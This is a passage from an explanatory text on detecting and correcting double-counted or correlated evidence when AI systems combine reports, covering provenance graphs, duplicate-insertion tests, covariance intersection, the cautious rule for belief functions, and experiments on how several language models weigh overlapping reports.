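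A graph of a report's sources can sometimes prove that the report adds no evidence. Suppose the record shows that an AI agent wrote a summary using only two documents that the reader has already taken into account. If nothing else involved in writing it carried information about the question, the summary has a likelihood ratio of 1 given those documents and shouldn't change the reader's belief. But a language model may add facts from its training, so a complete graph has to include the model as a source.

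If two reports share an ancestor but each adds something, the graph shows that they are related but not how strongly. Two analysts who read the same accounts might make the same mistake or independent ones, so Bara's memo experiment also needed an estimate of how strongly the model's reading errors were correlated.

A graph with no common ancestor also doesn't prove independence. Two surveys can use separate samples but miss the same kinds of people, and two sensors can fail in the same heat. The record may also be incomplete or false. If independent sources get more weight, people have a reason to hide that they copied. Bara suggests that cryptography might let a journalist prove that two stories have different sources without naming the sources, but leaves the design to future work.

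*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) shows how separate models can make the same mistake because of how they are set up. Four language models searched 15,600 annual reports for numerical limits in companies' loan conditions, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four followed the same rules and read the same passages, which a program had selected using keywords. The passages typically covered about 12% of a document.

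Gun explains why comparing the models can't reveal a mistake they share. If each model's answer is the truth plus a shared error plus an error of its own, then

answer A − answer B = A's own error − B's own error

Subtracting one source's estimate from another's cancels out both the truth and any error they share. The same holds for AI judges that score answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that neither the judges' scores nor their disagreements can identify a common error without an outside check or further assumptions.

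To test this, Gun changed one shared rule so that limits found in attached loan agreements also counted. The share of reports in which each model found a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. The new rule also reduced the apparent rise since the early 2000s in the share of companies disclosing such limits, from about 13 points to less than 8.

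Gun then had other language models read a sample of the reports in full. In about 5% of the cases where all four original models had found no limit, there was one. All 16 of these shared misses in the sample came from rules the four models had in common, such as the rule for which passages they received. A company that sent a human reviewer only the cases where the models disagreed would have missed all of them.

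The test with contradictory statements described earlier can expose some shared errors without an answer key. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that it exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers.

### Testing whether a system double-counts

Besides examining the evidence, developers can test the system that uses it by giving it evidence whose origins they know and measuring its confidence.

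The simplest test is to insert a duplicate. The developer records the system's confidence after one report, adds a copy, and records it again. If the system can tell that the second report is a copy, its confidence should stay the same. A system that ignores all new evidence would also pass, so the developer should try an independent report in place of the copy and calculate

weight given to the copy = (change in log-odds from the copy)/(change in log-odds from the independent report)

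A system should give a copied report a weight of 0, and a weight of 1 means that it counts the copy as fully independent. Suppose a system is 70% confident after one report, 80% after adding a copy, and 84.5% after adding an independent report instead. The weight is then about 0.64, which is the increase in log-odds from the copy divided by the increase from the independent report.

In the experiment on news copies, the judge phi4 accepted false claims more often with three copies than with ten, so testing only one number of copies can mislead. Adding unrelated reports to some prompts helps separate the effect of copies from the effect of length. Developers should also test rewrites and label the copies in some trials. If a system can't know that a report is a copy, some increase in confidence may be reasonable.

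A second test removes one source at a time. If three copies of a 70% report are the only evidence, confidence should stay at 70% until the last copy is removed, then fall to 50%. A system that double-counts will start at 92.7% and fall to 84.5% when one copy is removed.

Removing a source together with all its copies shows how much a conclusion depends on it. A developer might find that a system's confidence falls from 95% to 55% when every copy of one news agency's story is removed. Removing only one copy might have had no effect, because the others would still support the conclusion. The test can't identify unknown copies. If removing either of two reports makes little difference but removing both makes a large one, the reports might be copies, or they might be independent and each convincing alone.

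The third test compares a system's confidence with its accuracy on many cases with known answers, grouped by the number of reports in each case. If confidence and accuracy rise together as the number of reports grows, the extra reports are probably providing real evidence. If confidence rises faster, the system is giving them too much weight. If confidence exceeds accuracy by the same amount with one report as with ten, that suggests the system is overconfident in general.

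It is best to add reports to the same set of cases. Otherwise, claims with many reports may differ from claims with few in other ways, for example because big news stories are easier to check. Bara used this method with readings of a single memo. With one reading, the typical error was 0.96 times the stated standard deviation, which is about right. With 32 readings treated as independent, it was 5.47 times the stated standard deviation.

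This test detects shared errors from any cause, and it works without anyone knowing which reports are copies. It does require enough labelled cases. With 100 cases and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points, which is small enough to detect the 14.5-point error from counting one 70% report twice but not a much smaller one. The results apply only to similar cases. If a system was tested on financial memos, for example, news reports may contain a different amount of copying.

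| Method | What it detects | What it can miss | What the result allows us to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Long runs of the same words | Rewrites and translations | There are at most about this many separate sources |
| Entity novelty | Reports with few new names or numbers | Reworked articles with added details | This report is probably a rewrite |
| Embedding similarity | Similar meaning | The difference between copying and agreement | These reports say similar things |
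| Shared mistakes | The same unusual errors | Copies of accurate sources | Copying has this probability, given the assumed error rates |
| Provenance records | Recorded links between reports | Missing or false links, and shared causes | These reports share a source, or this one adds nothing new |
| Duplicate insertion | Confidence gained from a known copy | Kinds of copy not tested | The system gives a copy this much weight |
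| Source removal | Dependence on one source | Unknown copies | Without this source, confidence would be this much lower |
| Calibration by number of reports | Confidence that rises faster than accuracy | The cause of the dependence | With this many reports, the system is overconfident by this much |

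## How to combine evidence that may overlap

After tracing reports as far as possible, a reader still has to combine them into one estimate. The best method depends on how much the reader knows about how the reports depend on each other. Bara recommends modelling the dependence when it is known and combining the reports conservatively when it isn't. A reader with only a rough estimate of the correlation can discount the reports accordingly.

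### Known dependence

If two estimates share a known piece of evidence, the reader can subtract it once. In the earlier sensor example, B and C had each averaged their own reading with A's, so each sent D an estimate of precision 2. If D also knows A's reading, which has a precision of 1, it can calculate

[2 × (B's estimate) + 2 × (C's estimate) − 1 × (A's reading)]/3

The result is the plain average of the three readings, and its precision is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, the highest possible from these readings.

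Often nobody can take out the shared part, but the reader knows how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose two estimates of one quantity have error variances a and b, and their errors have covariance c (the correlation times both standard deviations). The best weighted average gives the first estimate a weight of (b − c)/(a + b − 2c) and the second the rest. Its variance is

(ab − c²)/(a + b − 2c)

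The table shows the result when the first estimate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4.

| Correlation | Weight on the second estimate | Variance of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second estimate adds nothing. At 0.8 it becomes useful again, but with a negative weight. The second estimate's error then tends to be a larger version of the first's, so if the second estimate is well above the first, both are probably too high. Using a negative weight is risky unless the correlation is well established. If the errors were actually independent, the weights for 0.8 would give a variance of 2.2, more than twice that of the first estimate alone.

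### Estimated dependence

To estimate the correlation, a reader can take past cases where the truth is known, subtract the truth from each report, and check how often the reports are wrong together. The reader can then use the effective-number formula to calculate how much the reports should count.

Even a rough estimate of the correlation can help. With two reports on each of 100 past cases, an estimated correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.09. The next table shows the effect of assuming the wrong correlation when averaging ten reports whose true correlation is 0.3.

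| Assumed correlation | How often the stated 95% interval is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 98% |

In Bara's memo experiment, the correction based on an estimated correlation worked well even though the model's reading errors didn't quite follow the normal distribution that the formula assumes. About 1.2% of the errors were more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with 0.27% in a normal distribution.

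The formula is less reliable when there are many yes/no reports. Suppose ten reports all come from one source, each is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between them is 0.3. If each report misstates the source independently, these figures imply that the source is right 81% of the time and each report misstates it 18% of the time. When all ten reports agree, they leave almost no doubt about what the source said, so the correct probability is 81%. The formula treats them as 2.7 independent reports, which gives 91%. Modeling the source directly is therefore safer for yes/no reports, as in the storm example, where the forecaster's accuracy set the limit.

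### Unknown dependence

Covariance intersection, which engineers use to avoid data incest in sensor networks, dates from a 1997 paper by Julier and Uhlmann. Given two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, the engineer chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and calculates

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂]

If two estimates with stated variances P₁ and P₂ are independent, the usual way to combine them is to add their precisions, 1/P₁ and 1/P₂. Covariance intersection averages the precisions instead, so the combined precision can never be higher than the larger of the two.

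*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the combined variance is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Covariance intersection, a conservative rule, gives 1/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1 with ω = 0.5. The true variance of the estimates' average is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is 0.5 if the errors are independent and 1 if the estimates are copies, so covariance intersection gives the variance for the worst case.

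For a single number, covariance intersection essentially keeps the more precise estimate. If the variances are 1 and 4, the best choice is ω = 1, which ignores the second estimate. The method is more useful for estimates with several parts, where covariance matrices replace the variances. Engineers then usually choose ω to minimise the total variance or a related measure of overall uncertainty, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains.

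Suppose one sensor locates a ship with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, while another sensor has these variances reversed. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in every direction, while assuming independence would give 0.9. An operator could also take each coordinate from the sensor that measures it better, for a variance of 1 in both. But if the errors in those two coordinates were perfectly correlated, the variance along a diagonal would be 2, so covariance intersection's 1.8 is the better guarantee for the position as a whole.

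The guarantee holds for any correlation, but only if none of the input estimates is overconfident, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) points out. After ten naive swaps, the two thermometers in the earlier example had a claimed precision of 1,024 but a true precision of 2. Applying covariance intersection at that point would preserve the false precision. Using it at every swap would have kept the claimed precision at 1.

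This result is safe, but it has only half the true precision. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the method's results as pessimistic because the method can't use any independent information in the estimates. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a tighter bound may exist.

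Knowing that some of the errors are independent allows a lower combined variance than knowing nothing about their overlap. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) studies a version of covariance intersection for cases where only part of the error might be shared. Suppose each of two estimates has a variance of 1, of which 0.6 comes from errors known to be independent and 0.4 from errors that might be shared. The split method gives a combined variance of 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 if all the errors were known to be independent and 1 if nothing were known about their overlap.

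### The cautious rule

A similar rule exists for belief functions, which represent evidence and can leave part of a belief uncommitted. Suppose a witness who is reliable 70% of the time says that a driver ran a red light. A belief function assigns 0.7 to the claim and leaves 0.3 uncommitted, because the testimony is not evidence either way if the witness is unreliable.

The standard method, Dempster's rule, assumes that witnesses are independent and multiplies the uncommitted parts. A second such witness reduces 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so belief in the claim rises to 0.91. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, introduced the cautious rule for reliable sources whose evidence may overlap. For simple evidence like this, it takes the smaller of the two uncommitted parts instead of multiplying them:

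w(A) = min[w₁(A), w₂(A)]

Here w₁(A) and w₂(A) are the amounts of belief that the two witnesses leave uncommitted about claim A. Both are 0.3, so the smaller value is also 0.3, and belief in A stays at 0.7 however many times the same testimony appears. The rule treats each claim separately, so if the second witness described the car's colour instead, that evidence would still count in full.

The cautious rule follows the least commitment principle (Destercke and Dubois, 2011), which is never to assume more belief than the evidence justifies. *Idempotent conjunctive and disjunctive combination of belief functions by distance minimization* recommends rules of this kind for networks that can't always track where information came from, such as improvised wireless networks. *Inter-Domain Fusion for Enhanced Intrusion Detection in Power Systems* (2021) considers the cautious rule for combining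 signs of an attack, because those signs may not be independent. The rule has the same drawback as covariance intersection: belief stays at 0.7 even when the two witnesses are independent.

### When counting each source once loses evidence

Many AI systems use a simpler, conservative rule and count each source once. An instruction to combine papers from the same trial stopped GPT-5.5 from crediting a trial twice. But reports from one source can each contain new evidence, which this rule discards.

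Shao and colleagues measured this loss with an artificial problem with an exact answer. A hidden state is either 0 or 1, and its prior probability of being 1 is 25%, 50% or 75%. Each of two sources makes its own reading of the state and issues three reports of that reading, some of which misstate it. Every report is right 65% of the time, but the correlation between errors in two reports from the same source varies.

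| Correlation within a source | How often a source's reading is right | How often a report misstates the reading | Weight of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 |

The last column is in units of one independent report. To see where 1.702 comes from, let a be the chance that the source's reading is right and e the chance that a report misstates it. Three reports can all say 1 because the source read 1 and they all passed it on, or because it read 0 and they all misstated it. The likelihood ratio of three such reports is therefore

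[a(1−e)³ + (1−a)e³]/[(1−a)(1−e)³ + ae³]

With a = 0.749 and e = 0.199, this is 0.387/0.135 = 2.87. The ratio for a single report is 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, and 1.86 to the power 1.702 is 2.87.

Suppose the prior is 50% and all six reports are 1. Counting each source once gives a probability of 77.5%, and counting every report gives 97.6%. The correct probability falls from 97.6% at the lowest correlation to 89.2%, 82.9% and finally 77.5% at the highest, so each rule is correct at one extreme and about 20 percentage points off at the other.

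The researchers tested an instruction for the model to count only the earliest report from each source. For this rule and several others, they calculated the average squared difference between the rule's answer and the exact probability, which is the avoidable part of the Brier score.

| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
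| Count each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Count every report as a fifth of one | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |

At the two lower correlations, keeping only the earliest report does more harm than counting everything. It is also worse than taking each source's majority, because the earliest report may disagree with the other two, and it gives an advantage to anyone who can control which report arrives first. The last rule, a fixed discount, is wrong even for exact copies because it counts three of them as 0.6 of a report instead of one. If the dependence is unknown, the majority rule looks like the best default of these four because it has the smallest maximum error.

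### How four models weighed the reports

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such problems to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The prompts explained how the reports arose and gave all the probabilities, so a model could in principle calculate the exact answer. The researchers worked out how much weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source.

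| Model | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 3 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.997 | 1.700 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.275 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.908 | 2.640 | 2.177 | 2.914 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.788 | 0.672 | 0.782 | 0.124 |

Opus and Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Haiku double-counted, giving three reports that had to be identical almost as much weight as three independent ones. Luna mostly ignored the reports, and more than half of its answers repeated the prior. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain much of the difference.

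In another test, the researchers replaced one report with a copy or paraphrase of an earlier one. Opus and Sol correctly gave the copy or paraphrase no extra weight, and they gave a new report from the same source exactly the correct extra weight. But the prompts labelled each report's origin, so the models didn't have to detect the copies.

When 998 of the problems were repeated with the dependence described only as low, moderate, high or very high, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched all 998 when given exact figures. In 276 of these problems the reports cancel out, so the answer is the prior at any level of dependence, and those problems probably account for most of the matches. The other answers can't be calculated exactly from a word like "moderate", but the models' estimates were still sensible. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing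 reports a weight of 1.86 and Sol gave them 1.71, compared with an exact figure of 1.70.

### Why the same instruction helped some models and harmed others

Next, the researchers added an instruction to count only each source's earliest report. The table shows how much the instruction reduced each model's average squared error, so a negative number means the error increased.

| Model | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
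|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.0440 | −0.0228 | −0.0123 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.0441 | −0.0230 | −0.0123 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.0295 | −0.0066 | +0.0095 | +0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.0140 | +0.0022 | +0.0047 | +0.0030 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case. Their answers had been almost perfect before, so using the rule added its full error to them. At a correlation of zero, this raised their expected Brier score to about a third above the best possible score.

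Haiku also followed the instruction in most cases, so its error afterwards was close to the rule's. Whether its error fell depended on how badly it had been double-counting. The error dropped from 0.0312 to 0.0010 when the reports were copies, but rose from 0.0139 to 0.0434 at a correlation of zero.

Luna improved without following the instruction. At a correlation of zero, it gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 problems where that answer differed from the prior. But the instruction made it rely somewhat less on the prior, and its error fell from 0.0789 to 0.0648. Its gains at the other three levels were small enough to be due to chance.

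A developer therefore can't judge such an instruction by checking whether the model obeys it. Shao and colleagues recommend running the model with and without the instruction on cases with known outcomes and comparing the Brier scores. They also tested a milder note, which said that copies add nothing and told the models to avoid both over- and under-counting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but when the reports were copies, it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did.

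### Why one recalibration can't fix double-counting

Recalibration corrects a system's confidence afterwards, without removing the double-counting. It replaces each stated probability with the share of past cases with that probability that turned out true. This works well if the system is overconfident in the same way every time. It works less well for double-counting, because the overconfidence depends on how many reports there are and how much they overlap.

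Suppose a system treats every report as independent, and each report is right 70% of the time. It gives a claim a probability of 92.7% whether the claim is supported by three independent reports or by three copies of one report. That is correct for the independent reports, but the correct probability for the copies is 70%. Recalibration uses only the system's stated probability, so it has to change both cases to the same new figure. If the two cases are equally common, that figure is about 81%, which is correct on average but about 11 points off in every case. If copies later make up 90% of cases, only 72% of the claims given 81% will be true.

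Recalibration also can't put claims in the right order. The system assigns 99.98% to a claim with ten copies of one report and 84.5% to a claim with two independent reports, although the second claim is more likely to be true. Lowering all the probabilities by the same formula still ranks the first claim higher.

Numerical estimates have the same problem. In Bara's memo experiment, the stated standard deviation was about right with one reading but more than five times too small with 32. Multiplying every stated standard deviation by 2.3 would make the intervals 2.4 times too wide with one reading and 2.4 times too narrow with 32. A separate correction for each number of reports would help, but 16 reports from one memo still need a very different correction from 16 reports on separate memos.

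It is better to account for the dependence first and recalibrate afterwards. Once Bara's calculation included both the shared memo and the correlated reading errors, the typical error was 0.95 to 0.96 times the stated standard deviation for every number of readings, so a single constant could correct the small remaining miscalibration.

### What to report with a confidence level

Readers can't tell from a single probability how much it depends on assumptions about overlap. A system that combines reports should also state how many distinct sources it relied on, what dependence it assumed between them, and how its answer would change under other assumptions.

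Suppose a system finds ten articles that support a claim, and text matching sorts them into three groups of copies. Each group counts as one report that is right 70% of the time, and the claim starts at even odds. Text matching can miss rewrites, so the system can reasonably assume at most three sources.

| Assumption about the three groups | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| They come from three independent sources | 92.7% |
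| Two of them repeat the same source | 84.5% |
| All three repeat one source | 70% |

The system could report that the claim is 93% likely if the three groups are independent, but only 70% likely if they all go back to one source. Someone who needs to be at least 80% sure would know that the decision depends on whether all three share a source, and could check that before looking for more articles. Averaging these figures would hide this.

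The number of sources alone doesn't establish how much independent evidence there is, because separate sources can share errors. For example, if one language model read all the sources, the system should report whether it treated the model's reading errors as independent.

It also helps to name the sources, because someone may later combine the answer with another system's. Suppose two systems each report 84.5% confidence based on two independent sources. If all four sources are different, the combined probability is 96.7%. If the systems share one source, it is 92.7%, and if they used the same two sources, it is still 84.5%. The reported confidence levels are the same in all three cases, so the reader needs the lists of sources to know which figure to use.
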